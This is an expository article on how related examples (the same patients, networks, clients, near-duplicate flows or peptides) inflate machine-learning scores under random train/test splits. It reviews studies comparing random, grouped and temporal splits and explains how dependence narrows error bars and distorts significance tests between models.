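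$$w_{cv} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Cov}\big(L_2(\hat{y}_i^{cv}), y_i\big) - \mathrm{Cov}\big(L_2(\hat{y}_{te}), y_{te}\big).$$

Here ŷ_i^cv is the prediction for example i when its fold is held out, and ŷ_te is the prediction for a future case. In the full version, each covariance is taken with the inputs fixed and then averaged over them. The bias is the extra covariance between prediction and label in cross-validation compared with the intended use. The AUC is not an average of losses, so Yuval and Rosset treat it separately, correcting the true and false positive rates at each threshold.

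Suppose every host is infected in half of all networks and none is infected in the other half. The model gives each host the label of the most similar host in its training data. Under a random split, that host is nearly always in the same network, so the prediction equals the label and the error rate is zero. In a new network, the most similar training host comes from another network, whose state is unrelated, so the model is wrong half the time. The formula gives the same gap, because the covariance of 2ŷ − 1 with y is twice the variance of y, or 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, under the random split and zero in a new network.

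The formula does not work for the 20 networks with variance 4, because the model there changes its rule. In a known network it predicts the mean of that network's hosts, and in a new one it predicts the overall mean. These predictions have very different variances, 4.11 and 0.205, so the term L₁ no longer cancels. The covariance between prediction and outcome is 4 under the random split and 0 in a new network, and the formula gives 2 × 4 = 8, almost double the true gap. Putting the variances back gives the correct figure:

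$$w_{cv} = 0.205 - 4.111 + 8 \approx 4.09.$$

For the model that always predicts the overall mean, the rule stays the same and the short formula is exact. The covariance under the random split is 4 × 9/199 ≈ 0.18, and the gap is twice that, 0.36.

### Labelling a known network or a new one

Suppose a security team has measured some hosts in each of its networks and wants predictions for the rest. If it chose the measured hosts at random, the unmeasured hosts relate to them exactly as a held-out host relates to the other measured hosts. The team can therefore trust a random split, even though the hosts are strongly dependent. If it started with hosts that had raised alarms, the rest will differ from the measured ones, and neither a random split nor a grouped one will reliably estimate prediction accuracy on them.

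A vendor that trains on 20 customers' networks and sells the model to a twenty-first has to hold out whole networks for testing, because the training data contains no information about the new network's effect.

Predicting outcomes for a known network at a later time falls between these cases. Rabinowicz and Rosset mention using data collected in several cities at one time to predict outcomes in the same cities at another. Yuval and Rosset model this with two separate effects, one for the entity and one for the day of the observation. Under a random split, test observations share both effects with the training data, but a future observation of a known entity shares only the entity effect.

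The difference can be large. Suppose half the variance of the network effect is permanent and the other half changes from year to year. The model predicts next year's outcome for a host from this year's mean of ten hosts in the same network. The permanent part cancels, but this year's temporary part and next year's are unrelated and have variance 2 each, so the error is 2 + 2 + 1 + 1/10 = 5.1. This is nearly as large as the error for a new network, but a random split of this year's data would still give 1.11. If none of the effect were permanent, the error would be 9.1, and the team would do better to predict the overall mean for every host.

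### The two fraud analysts

The condition also explains why, in *Beyond IID*, Alice needs a random split to find past fraud and Bob needs a temporal one to stop new fraud. Alice's unlabelled transactions come from the same period as her labelled ones. If a thief used a stolen card ten times in one week and investigators have already labelled six of those purchases, those six can legitimately help find the other four. A random split preserves this help, whereas a temporal split would remove some of it. As with the security team, this assumes that the labelled transactions are a random selection. If investigators labelled the most suspicious ones first, the remaining fraud is likely to be harder to find.

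When Bob judges Monday's purchase, he will never have the label for Thursday's purchase on the same card. A random split most overestimates the performance of models that are good at exploiting links between such purchases, so it may also lead him to choose the wrong model.

A temporal split does not separate the customers, so many of them will appear both before and after the cut. According to the benchmark's creators, choosing one kind of split leaves the other kind of dependence in place. This overlap is correct for Bob, because he will keep dealing with the same customers. If he wanted to sell his model to another bank, he would have to hold out customers as well.

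### Splitting medical data by record or by patient

Saeb and colleagues wrote their paper because many studies of phone and wearable sensors, including 28 of the 62 they reviewed, split their recordings at random. They argued that researchers must split by patient for diagnosis, because the model will be used on new people. For prognosis, in which a model tracks a person already in its training data, they argued that researchers should train on that person's earlier records and test on later ones. Two of the paper's reviewers, Max Little and Gaël Varoquaux, responded in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), which also contains a reply from Saeb and colleagues.

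Little agreed that models can learn to recognise patients but rejected splitting by patient as the remedy. In his mixture model, each person has their own distribution and every record is an independent draw from the mixture of these distributions. The records are then i.i.d., and a random split is what cross-validation theory requires. Splitting by patient would violate the theory, because the held-out person's records have a different distribution from the training records. Little supported this with voice data from people with Parkinson's disease. The feature he plotted had a different distribution in every person, while the average correlation between one person's successive records was only 0.06.

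Little's argument is right for new records of the same patients. Once we know which patient the records come from, they are independent, just as the tosses of a coin are independent once we know its bias. But when a clinic sees a new patient, the training set contains nothing about that patient's distribution, and a random split tests the model only on people whose distributions the training set has already sampled. The low correlation between successive records does not support his argument, because it measures how records vary around each person's average and leaves out the average itself. Hosts in the 20 networks are likewise uncorrelated once their network's effect is subtracted, but over all networks, the correlation between two hosts in the same network is 0.8.

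Varoquaux drew the same distinction in terms of averages. When a model is meant to diagnose new people, the relevant error is an average over people, so all of a person's data belong in either the training set or the test set. For a prognosis about someone with a known history, the error is conditional on that person, and their data belong in both sets.

The mismatch that troubled Little therefore belongs in the test. A held-out patient differs from the patients in the training set, but so will the next patient at the clinic. Saeb and colleagues replied that if a study recruits people at random from the target population, a person the algorithm has not seen is for practical purposes no different from anyone outside the study. They added that with a random split of a small dataset, a model could appear to diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses. They rejected the random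 split even for prognosis, because it lets a model use a patient's future data to predict the past.

Little's other explanation for the gap deserves more weight. If only one person in a small study has a certain form of the disease, holding out that person removes the pattern from the training data, so no model could learn it. The score by patient would be too pessimistic, and the score by record might be closer to the truth. In Saeb and colleagues' own activity data, the error under a split by person was 27% when the model trained on one person and about 7% when it trained on 29. A grouped split that holds out a large share of a small study will therefore understate the performance of a model that the developer later trains on everyone.

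*Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019) describes a test that separates the two explanations. The test shuffles the diagnoses between people, so that a patient might become a "control", but gives all of one person's records the same new label. The shuffled labels contain no information about the disease, although a model can still learn which label goes with which person. The test then splits the records at random, trains a model, and repeats the procedure from the shuffle onwards many times. If the model can't recognise people, the AUCs should centre on 0.5.

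With shuffled diagnoses for voice recordings from 11 men with Parkinson's disease and 11 without it, the random split gave AUCs centred on 0.95. The real diagnoses gave practically the same figure, so the model had learned to recognise the men and, as far as the test could detect, nothing about the disease. Underfitting can't explain this result, because the shuffled labels left no disease pattern for the model to miss. Little's mixture model doesn't justify the random split either. In the simulation based on it, each artificial person had their own average, and the AUC was 0.89 with no disease effect.

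Recordings of people tapping on a phone gave a more mixed result. Chaibub Neto and colleagues reported in 2017 that, under a random split, only 1.4% of the shufflings did as well as the real diagnoses, so the model had learned something about the disease as well as the people. The evidence was weaker under a split by person, where 5.5% of shufflings did as well. They accepted that underfitting was part of the reason, and the result became clearer when they increased the number of people from 22 to 290. Both effects are real, but a shortage of patients does not explain most of what the random split gained in the voice data.

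Little was also right that a grouped split does not remove every false clue. If the healthy volunteers are younger than the patients, a model can detect age instead of disease. It will then do well on held-out people from the same study and badly in a clinic where healthy and sick people are similar in age. The problem comes from how the study recruited its volunteers, and Chaibub Neto and colleagues dealt with it by matching patients and healthy volunteers by age before running their tests.

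Some researchers now report both scores. *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation*, a study of 24 minipigs with three blood samples each, describes this as current best practice, on the grounds that splitting by record overestimates performance and splitting by animal underestimates it. Comparing the two scores can show that a model is recognising individuals, but the true performance may not be near their midpoint. For a host in a new network, for example, the two error estimates are 1.11 and 5.22, and the true error is 5.21.

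## How large has the error been in practice?

Measured gaps in accuracy between splits range from zero to about 50 percentage points. In most of these comparisons, researchers score a model under a random split and again under a grouped or temporal one. If the second split matches the intended use, the gap estimates how far the random split overstates performance. Related examples on both sides of the random split can cause this gap, but so can harder test cases in the grouped or temporal split, a change in the distribution, or less varied training data.

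### Network traffic

Encryption hides the content of internet traffic, but not the size, timing or direction of the packets. Network operators use these features to work out which service the traffic belongs to. In machine learning for this task, each example is usually a flow, which *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (Pekár, Plný and Hynek, 2026) defines as a sequence of packets that share identifiers such as source and destination addresses and ports.

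Jerabek, Luxemburk and colleagues (2025), in *When Simple Model Just Works*, tested a simple classifier on 12 network traffic datasets. The classifier compares the first few packets of a new flow with those of every training flow, adds up the differences, and copies the label of the closest matches. One dataset holds flows from 102 web services that use QUIC, an encrypted transport protocol. On this dataset, the classifier was right 79.41% of the time under a random split. When the researchers trained it on week 44, it scored 75.53% on week 45, 71.88% on week 46 and 70.99% on week 47. The random-split score was therefore 3.9 to 8.4 points higher than the scores on later weeks.

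Part of this gap may come from near-identical flows on both sides of the random split, and part may come from drift. Google changed the certificates of most of its services in week 45, which changed the packet features. None of the three test weeks supplied any training data, so the further loss of 4.5 points between week 45 and week 47 must come from some change in the traffic. For an operator who trains a model once and runs it for three weeks, the random split overestimates performance by the whole gap, whatever the cause. But the operator needs to know the cause to reduce the error, because retraining on newer traffic helps against drift and removing near-copies from the test set does not.

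Separating network addresses had a larger effect. Another dataset contains traffic from DNS over HTTPS, an encrypted way of looking up internet addresses, and each flow belongs to one of two classes. The simple classifier scored 98.66% under a random split and 79.61% when no address appeared in both the training and test sets. Jerabek and colleagues also calculated the highest accuracy any classifier could reach on each test set, which is limited because identical flows sometimes have different labels. If six of ten identical flows belong to one class and four to the other, no classifier can get more than six right. This maximum was nearly the same under both splits (98.79% for the random split, 98.59% for the other), so conflicting labels do not explain the drop. Part of the drop may still come from a shift in distribution, if the servers in the test set behave differently from those in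 the training set.

Exact copies made over 50% of the flows redundant in more than half of the datasets. The simple classifier did better on datasets with a larger share of copies with matching labels (a rank correlation of 0.74), and Jerabek and colleagues are sure that this is because copies fell on both sides of the split. But we can't tell from that correlation how much of the accuracy would be lost in real use. Repetitive traffic is easier to classify, and future traffic will be repetitive too, because programs keep sending the same requests and people keep fetching the same pages. The researchers accept that copies are harmless where they would also occur in real use.

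### Future links in a network

Link prediction means forecasting which unconnected pairs in a network will connect. In *Experimental Evaluation of Train and Test Split Strategies in Link Prediction*, de Bruin, Veenman and colleagues (2021) compared ways of splitting the data on six networks of messages, replies and joint papers. They took about 50,000 links from each network, listed the unconnected pairs two steps apart, and recorded which of them connected during the next 10,000 links.

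For the random split, they trained a model on three quarters of these pairs and tested it on the rest. For the temporal split, they trained it on pairs from this first period, then tested it on pairs still unconnected at the end, checking which ones connected over the next 10,000 links. The model used only features of the network's shape, such as how many neighbours two people had in common. The scores are average precision and are all low because very few pairs ever connect.

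| Network | Random split | Temporal split | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Ubuntu (replies) | 0.023 | 0.0046 | 80% |
| Slashdot (replies) | 0.0076 | 0.0021 | 72% |
| Digg (replies) | 0.0043 | 0.0014 | 67% |
| Physics co-authors | 0.012 | 0.0048 | 60% |
| Stack Overflow (replies) | 0.0029 | 0.0013 | 55% |
| Enron (emails) | 0.016 | 0.012 | 25% |

The result for Ask Ubuntu, a question-and-answer site, held on average across ten separate periods of its history, with a mean of 0.025 under the random split and 0.0061 under the temporal split.

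If one user suddenly becomes active, a random split puts some of that user's new links in the training set, which makes the rest easier to predict. A model that forecasts real future links can't train on any of them because they don't exist yet.

Part of the fall may nevertheless occur because average precision drops when positive cases become rarer. The temporal test starts from a network of about 60,000 links instead of 50,000, which probably contains more unconnected pairs for about the same number of new links. If the number of pairs grew with the square of the number of links, it would rise by 44%, and the share of positives would fall by about 30%. That could explain the whole drop in the Enron network but not the 80% drop in Ask Ubuntu.

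### Legal documents from new clients

In the blog post *The Perils of Point-Level Train/Test Splits* (2019), Witten describes a model that had to find the investor's name in legal documents. The company had a few thousand documents from a few hundred clients. Early versions scored in the high 80s or low 90s on held-out documents, but below 50 on documents from new clients.

The model's most heavily weighted features were investors' names. A client's documents often name the same investor, so a random split put those names in both the training set and the test set. The model could therefore score well without learning much about the words that tend to precede an investor's name. When the team put all of each client's documents in either the training set or the test set, the test accuracy matched the accuracy on real new documents.

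This is an anecdote, without exact scores or a description of the test. But unlike the researchers in nearly all the formal studies, the team saw how the model performed in its intended use. Those researchers compared one held-out score with another and had to argue that the lower one was closer to the truth.

### Other causes of a gap

The 20 networks of ten hosts show how a gap can exaggerate the effect of leakage. A developer who leaves out one network at a time gets an error of 5.22. A developer who trains on ten networks and tests on the other ten gets

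$$4 + 1 + \tfrac{4}{10} + \tfrac{1}{100} = 5.41.$$

Neither test has related hosts in both the training and test sets. The second error is higher only because the model was trained on fewer networks, so its estimate of their overall mean is less precise. The final model, trained on all 20, has a true error of 5.205 in a new network. Someone who compared 5.41 with the 1.11 from a random split would wrongly attribute about 0.2 of the difference to leakage, when it comes from the smaller training set.

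The extra error is small here because the model learns little from other networks. It can be much larger when a model has to learn a general pattern from a few groups, as with the activity recordings that Saeb and colleagues used.

Research on machine faults has the same problem. Bearings hold rotating shafts in place, and a damaged one vibrates differently from a healthy one. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) cites four earlier studies in which accuracy fell from nearly 100% to around 40% to 60% when no faulty bearing had recordings in both the training and test sets. In two of the studies, the same healthy bearings still appeared in both sets. None of the four controlled for the number of bearings in the training set. A split by bearing trains the model on fewer bearings than a random split, which includes them all, so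 the model sees fewer examples of what a fault can look like.

Vieira and colleagues trained models on different numbers of bearings from one set of vibration recordings, then tested them only on bearings not used in training. Models trained on more bearings did better, even though the researchers adjusted the length of training so that every model processed about the same number of samples.

### Matching the size of the training set

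The simplest control is to give both splits the same number of training examples, as Roth did for temporal data. In Roth's walk-forward evaluation, the model trains on the earliest rows and predicts the next block, then trains on a longer stretch and predicts the block after that. The early training sets are small, so the score would probably be lower than in ordinary cross-validation even if time made no difference. Roth therefore ran a second random test with the same training-set sizes but shuffled rows. The amount of training data cannot explain the gap between this test and the walk-forward one.

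With this control, the gap in AUC averaged 0.023 across 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, and only 57% of them had a positive gap. The gap was about 0.03 for both electricity prices and a drug directory. For credit-card fraud, it was 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 rows but only 0.013 on the full 284,000, so the size of the gap can depend heavily on how much of a dataset the researcher uses. The shuffling also doesn't separate the effects of drift and dependence, because shuffled training sets contain both near neighbours of the test rows and examples of the test period's conditions.

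In *Refnd*, Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026) matched training sizes in a study of peptides (short chains of amino acids). They predicted how strongly each of 11,059 peptides inhibits the bacterium *E. coli*. Many of the peptides are slight variations on one another and have similar effects. A fixed protein language model turned each sequence into 960 numbers, and they trained a linear model and a small neural network on those numbers.

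The researchers compared a random split with two designed to keep similar peptides together. One used MMseqs2, an established program for clustering sequences, and the other used their own program, Refnd, which also drops training peptides that are too similar to a test peptide. Since this makes the Refnd training set smaller, they cut the other training sets to the same size, about 5,200 peptides. The scores below are correlations between predicted and measured potency, averaged over ten splits of each kind.

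| Model | Random split | MMseqs2 | Refnd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.599 | 0.553 | 0.516 |
| Neural network | 0.664 | 0.575 | 0.505 |

The amount of training data cannot explain these differences, but its variety might. About 5,200 peptides drawn at random will include members of most families, while the same number chosen by Refnd excludes whole families. The objection about missing bearings therefore applies here too.

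### Testing one model on familiar and unfamiliar groups

To deal with that objection, Vieira and colleagues trained a single model and tested it on new recordings from bearings in the training set and on recordings from other bearings. Both tests use the same training data, so its size and variety cannot cause the gap between the two results.

They first tried this on artificial data, where they could calculate the best possible score. They simulated 48 bearings, half of them faulty. Three features carried real information about faults, with a mean of 1.5 in one class and 0 in the other, and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Another 48 features each identified a single bearing. The best rule for an unfamiliar bearing averages the three useful features and puts the threshold halfway between the class means, at 0.75. This average has a standard deviation of 1/√3, or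 about 0.577, so the threshold is 1.30 standard deviations from each class mean, and the rule is correct 90.3% of the time.

Both models beat this limit on familiar bearings, which is possible only if a model recognises individual bearings. They scored lower on unfamiliar bearings. The gap narrowed as the researchers added bearings to the training set, because the models relied more on the useful features.

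The researchers ran the same kind of test on real recordings and concluded that leakage, not reduced variety, caused the drop. In data from Paderborn University, splits that put segments or repeats of the same recording set-up in both the training and test sets gave accuracies of almost 100%. Such scores are common in the field. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025, and 16 reported results above 98%. Eight of the 18 split the data at random, nine split it by operating condition, such as the load on the machine, and one gave no details.

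This design still needs the two groups of bearings to be equally difficult. Researchers can arrange that by choosing the training bearings at random and repeating the experiment many times, so that each bearing is sometimes in the training set and sometimes not. On average, any remaining gap between the groups then comes from testing on bearings that were also used in training.

Without such an exchange, testing one model twice can still give a misleading gap. One of the traffic datasets examined by Jerabek and colleagues has a single training set and two test sets that cover the same five Google services. A script generated one test set in much the same way as the training data, and people using the services produced the other. The simple classifier scored 98% on the scripted traffic and 71.08% on the human traffic, while the best published model fell from 98.63% to 80.45%. The human traffic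 contained no copies of training flows, but people also behave differently from scripts, so it is unclear from these scores how much each difference contributed to the drops.

### Close relatives and exact copies

In the peptide study, Lavertu and colleagues also tested a single model on one random split, sorting the test peptides by their similarity to their nearest relative in the training set. The neural network's correlation was 0.729 for the 1,494 peptides that matched a training peptide in at least 80% of their sequence, and 0.498 for the 231 with a match of 50% or less. The average over the whole test set mostly reflects the close relatives because there are many more of them.

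Peptides without close relatives may be harder to predict for other reasons, such as unusual lengths or measurements from less careful experiments. A correlation also tends to be lower in a group whose true values vary less. So familiarity may not explain all of the 0.231 difference.

Still, the two kinds of evidence are consistent. The neural network scored 0.498 on distant peptides when its training set included most families, and 0.505 under the Refnd split, where many families were missing. If lost variety were the main reason for the low Refnd score, the first score should have been clearly higher. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of test peptides differ, but it suggests that the absence of those families lowered the network's score only slightly. The linear model scored 0.448 and 0.516 respectively, a larger gap that also counts against lost variety as the explanation.

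In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) examined the 128 datasets of the UCR archive, the standard benchmark for classifying time series, and found that 17 had at least one test series identical to a training series. They ran a classifier called MiniRocket on these 17 datasets and scored the copied test series separately from the rest. The last column below is the weighted average of the two scores.

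| Dataset | Copied share of test set | Accuracy on copies | Accuracy on the rest | Accuracy on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | 37.2% | 100% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Crop | 16.4% | 99.2% | 72.2% | 76.6% |
| Worms | 13.0% | 100% | 70.1% | 74.0% |
| ElectricDevices | 2.7% | 36.5% | 75.2% | 74.2% |
| InlineSkate | 1.1% | 100% | 47.1% | 47.7% |

A large gap between copies and other cases does not always distort the overall score. In InlineSkate, the gap is 53 points, but the copies add only 0.6 points to the overall score because there are just six among 550 test series. PowerCons has the largest share of copies, but they add only 0.3 points because the classifier gets nearly everything right. In Crop, the copies add 4.4 points.

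In ElectricDevices, the copies lower the score. Some identical series have different labels in the training and test sets, so a classifier that reproduces the training label gets the test series wrong. Conflicting labels are also common in security data. Jerabek and colleagues found that more than half of the malicious flows in two well-known intrusion datasets were identical to harmless ones.

The copied series may have been easier to classify anyway, so accuracy on the remaining series is only a rough guide to how the classifier would have done without copies. In a more direct test, Swelam and colleagues removed the duplicates from the training sets and trained again. Accuracy fell on several datasets.

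### Changes in the ranking of models

In several of these studies, some models gained much more than others from related examples, so a random split may not identify the best model.

Vieira and colleagues compared logistic regression with a small decision tree on the artificial bearing data. Logistic regression can memorise many bearings because it gives each of the 48 identifying features its own weight. The tree was only three decisions deep, so it had little capacity to memorise them. Logistic regression performed better on familiar bearings, but the tree performed better on unfamiliar ones once the training set contained at least four bearings.

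The ranking of the peptide models also changed. The neural network led the linear model by 0.065 under the random split and by 0.022 under MMseqs2, but trailed it by 0.011 under Refnd. That last difference is small compared with the variation between splits, which had a standard deviation of nearly 0.04, so it is safer to conclude that the network's advantage disappeared than that the linear model is better. On the 231 distant peptides in the random split, the network still led by 0.05.

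Roth measured this effect on a large scale by copying test rows into the training set. Naive Bayes, a simple method that treats the inputs as unrelated, gained the least, and unrestricted decision trees gained the most. When copies replaced 5% of the rows, the AUC of decision trees rose by 0.011 more than that of logistic regression. At 30%, the difference was 0.064, enough to reverse many close comparisons.

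As part of its benchmark, *Beyond IID* compares the rankings of six types of model under grouped and random splits on two grouped datasets. One, called musk, describes the shapes that molecules can take, and the other concerns how long algorithms take to solve logic problems. Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order under both splits minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.60 for musk and 0.49 for the algorithm data. Leaving ties aside, about a fifth of the pairs changed order for musk and a quarter for the algorithm data.

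On the musk data, almost every model had an error of zero under the random split, so the models could hardly be ranked. The split made good and bad models look alike more than it favoured the wrong ones. The random split also made the algorithm data easier, but not trivial, so the changed ranking there is better evidence that some models benefited more than others.

Something similar may have happened in traffic classification. On four randomly split security datasets, the simple classifier came within 0.09 to 1.15 points of the best published result. On two datasets split by time, it trailed by 4.86 and 7.96 points. More sophisticated models may have a substantial advantage only when the traffic changes. But the split can't be the whole explanation, because the simple classifier also trailed by 7.29 points on one randomly split dataset of 500 applications.

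The choice of split can affect the finished model as well as its score. Developers usually choose a model's settings by testing several versions on part of the training data. Another experiment in *Beyond IID* kept the final test sets grouped or temporal and made these internal tests either random or matched to the task. Linear models and LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, did better on the final test when the internal tests were matched, while a third method, also based on trees, hardly changed. A developer who uses random internal tests may therefore pick the wrong settings and end up with a worse model, even if the final score is accurate.

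### Small gaps and unmeasured ones

In some data, the gap is close to zero. Roth included 92 datasets of currency prices as a check, because past prices reveal almost nothing about future ones. The random test scored 0.006 lower than the walk-forward test on average. When there is no pattern to learn, training on rows near the test rows does not help. In 23 datasets whose "time" columns did not record when anything happened, such as hours worked per week, the average gap was 0.002.

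Roth had only one grouped dataset, about clicks on advertisements. Keeping each advertisement on one side of the split lowered the AUC by about 0.01. Roth expects larger gaps for patients and customers, but public datasets seldom include the identifiers needed to measure them.

Related examples can also be useless to a model, or even misleading. Vieira and colleagues describe a bearing that is healthy at first and later develops a fault. If its healthy recordings are in the training set and its faulty ones are in the test set, a model that recognises the bearing will tend to label the faulty recordings healthy. They consider this a harder test than usual and do not count it as leakage.

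The typical gap is hard to estimate because researchers often choose data in which they expect to find one. Lavertu and colleagues picked the peptides because so many were closely related, and the two grouped datasets in *Beyond IID* served as examples. Roth's 14 temporal datasets are closer to a neutral sample, since they came from a search of 1,853 datasets for genuine timestamps, but they are few and contain only tabular data.

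The audit of the UCR archive gives a better idea of how often the problem could arise. Swelam and colleagues judged that the test set depended on the training set in 41 of the 128 datasets. These were the 17 with exact copies and 24 others in which the training and test sets shared a source in a way that did not suit the task. In one of the 24, the model has to recognise hand movements, and the same five people appear in both sets. Sharing people would be right if the task were to identify them, provided that the test used fresh recordings.

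The 41 splits are doubtful, but their scores may not be inflated. The audit did not measure how much shared sources raised accuracy in the 24 datasets that had them. Only seven datasets had clearly separate sources. For another 65, the available records did not show which series came from the same person, object or session, so anyone making a grouped split would first have to recover that information.

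## How certain is a score when the test examples depend on one another?

If a model tends to fail on related examples together, the usual error bar is too narrow, even for an unbiased score. The true uncertainty can be several times larger, depending on how many examples are related and how strongly their errors are correlated.

### The variance of an error rate

Wang, Neville and colleagues (2011), in *Correcting Bias in Statistical Tests for Network Classifier Evaluation*, give a formula for this uncertainty. Suppose a model has a true error rate p, and a developer tests it on n examples, some of them linked. Errors on linked examples have an average correlation of ρ, and errors on unlinked examples are independent. The variance of the measured error rate is

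$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left[1 + \rho\,\frac{|L|}{n}\right],$$

where |L| is the number of linked pairs and each pair counts twice, once in each order. This is the general formula for the variance of a score, with a variance of p(1 − p) for each error and covariances that add up to |L|ρp(1 − p).

Now suppose the examples fall into separate groups of m, with links between all the members of a group. Each example has m − 1 links, so |L| = n(m − 1), and the bracket becomes

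$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

This factor is called the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent examples that would give an equally precise score.

Take 1,000 test hosts in 20 networks of 50, an error rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.3 between errors in the same network. The factor is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the effective sample size is about 64. The standard error is 3.8 percentage points instead of 0.95, and the 95% interval runs from about 2.6% to 17.4% instead of from 8.1% to 11.9%. Other ways of collecting 1,000 hosts give very different results:

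| Networks | Hosts in each | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 5 | 2.2 | 455 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 50 | 15.7 | 64 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 200 | 60.7 | 16 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 300.7 | 3.3 | 16.4 |

Testing more hosts from the same networks soon adds little, because the effective sample size stays below the number of networks divided by ρ. For 20 networks and a correlation of ρ = 0.3, that limit is 67, and 50 hosts per network already give 64. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives the reverse calculation for a single group. Matching n₀ independent examples takes n₀(1 − ρ)/(1 − n₀ρ) dependent ones, and this number becomes infinite when n₀ρ reaches 1. At the same correlation of 0.3, no number of hosts from one network can match four independent hosts.

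Even a weak correlation matters in a large group. If 1,000 hosts share one network and the correlation between their errors is only 0.01, the design effect is still 11.

The right error bar, like the right split, depends on the intended use. A correlation of 0.3 means that error rates differ widely between networks, with a standard deviation of about 16 points around the average of 10%. A vendor who wants to know the error rate on new networks has to account for which 20 happened to be in the test, which gives a standard error of 3.8 points. If the model will only run on those 20, the only uncertainty comes from which hosts were chosen within each network. With equally large networks and hosts chosen at random, the standard error is then √(0.7 × 0.09/1,000), or about 0.8 points.

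### Why random attributes looked useful

A small effective sample can also mislead a learning algorithm. In Jensen and Neville's film experiment with random attributes, the algorithm selected useless studio attributes in 74% of trials, but selected attributes of each of the other four object types in only 5% to 7%.

A theorem in the same paper explains the studios' advantage. If every film has one studio and all of a studio's films have the same label, the measured association between a studio attribute and the label varies as much by chance as it would with one film per studio. A second film from the same studio adds a row to the dataset, but its attribute and label are copies of the first film's, so the effective sample size is the number of studios. If a studio's films only tend to have the same label, the effective sample size is somewhere between the number of studios and the number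 of films.

The algorithm ranked attributes by chi-square, a measure of association that grows in proportion to the number of rows. If every studio made ten films with identical labels, a chance match between an attribute and the studios' success would therefore score ten times as high as with one film per studio.

Jensen and Neville also simulated 10,000 datasets of 1,000 objects for each combination of linkage and autocorrelation levels. They compared the 95th percentile of the chi-square scores with 3.84, its value for independent data. When linkage and autocorrelation were both near their maximum, the effective sample size fell by almost a factor of ten.

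For the 1,383 real films, they estimated effective sample sizes of 1,164 for director attributes, 971 for actors, 851 for producers and 36 for studios. They considered 36 almost certainly too small, because the data included 128 studios. But the number of studios is a safe lower limit only if the studios are equally large. Suppose one studio made 91 of 100 films, nine others made one each, and all films from the same studio have the same label. The share of successful films then depends almost entirely on the largest studio, and the formula from Wang and colleagues gives an effective sample size of 1.2, even though there are ten studios. A few large studios could also have lowered the effective size in the real data. The figure of 36 is still rough, because the scores for studio attributes included more extreme values than the theoretical distribution used to estimate it.

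Knowing the variance did not help Jensen and Neville choose better attributes. They estimated it for each attribute by drawing new samples from their data, then tried ranking attributes by the lower end of their confidence intervals. They also tried grouping attributes with similar scores and ranking each group by variance.

### False differences between two models

Researchers often have one large network and want to know which of two models labels its nodes better. They commonly hide the labels of a random part of the network, train both models on the rest, and compare error rates on the hidden part. They repeat this with, say, ten random splits, then apply a paired t-test to the ten differences in error rate. The average difference counts as significant if it is large relative to its estimated standard error. At the usual 5% level, the test should find a significant difference between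 two equally good models 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which this happened up to 50% of the time.

The test sets overlap. If a network has 300 nodes and each split leaves 30% of them labelled, each test set has 210 nodes, and any two share 147 on average. Ten splits produce 2,100 predictions about only 300 nodes. Since a model tends to get the same nodes wrong every time, the ten scores are very similar. In the t-test, this similarity counts as evidence that the scores are precise.

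Wang and colleagues calculate how much the overlap shrinks the variance. They suppose that a share p of the nodes are hard, and that the model gets a hard node wrong with probability q in any one split. The remaining nodes have a low error rate, chosen so that the overall rate is p. If errors on different nodes are independent and the network has N nodes, the variance between splits is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left[1 - \frac{n-1}{N-1}\left(\frac{q-p}{1-p}\right)^2\right].$$

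When q equals p, no node is harder than any other, and the bracket is 1. With the values in their simulations (p = 0.1 and q = 0.9) and 210 of 300 nodes in each test set, the bracket is 0.45, so the scores vary less than half as much as scores from independent test sets would.

Links between nodes make the mismatch worse because they raise the true variance, but most of the increase does not show up in the spread of scores when every test set comes from the same network. Suppose each test node has ten linked neighbours in the test set and the correlation between linked errors is 0.2, so that ρ|L|/n is 2. The standard deviation of the score should then be 3.6 points, but the full formula in the paper implies that scores from the overlapping splits would have a standard deviation of only 1.8 points. The t-test then divides this smaller figure by the square root of ten, as if the splits were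 ten separate measurements.

If one model happens to do better than another on a large cluster of linked nodes, it will do better on that cluster in nearly every split, and the t-test will show a consistent advantage. The other model might be ahead in another network from the same source.

### Network cross-validation

Network cross-validation removes the overlap between test sets. For a network of 300 nodes in which the models may see 30% of the labels, it works as follows:

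1. Divide the nodes into ten test sets of 30 that have no nodes in common.
2. For one test set, choose 90 training nodes from the other 270 and reveal their labels.
3. Leave the remaining 180 nodes in the network without labels.
4. Let each model predict the labels of all 210 unlabelled nodes together, because its prediction for one node can affect its predictions for the neighbours.
5. Score only the 30 test nodes, then repeat from step 2 for the next test set.
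6. Apply the paired t-test to the ten differences between the models' scores.

Each node now counts once in the comparison. The 180 unscored nodes stay in the network so that the test nodes keep all their neighbours. Some dependence remains, because linked nodes can be in different test sets and the training sets still overlap. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, the method still kept false differences uniformly low.

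Network cross-validation seldom leads a researcher to conclude that one model is better when it isn't, but it has less power, the probability of detecting a real difference. A test set of 30 nodes gives a much noisier score than one of 210. When the two simulated models differed by 4 percentage points, network cross-validation detected the difference only 20% of the time.

Wang and colleagues therefore went back to overlapping test sets and corrected the variance instead. Their correction is the difference between the variance that independent test sets would have and the smaller variance of overlapping ones. To calculate it, the researcher counts the network's nodes and links and uses the test results to estimate the average error rate, how consistently the models get the same nodes wrong, and the correlation between errors on linked nodes. With this correction, the test detected the 4-point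 difference 80% of the time.

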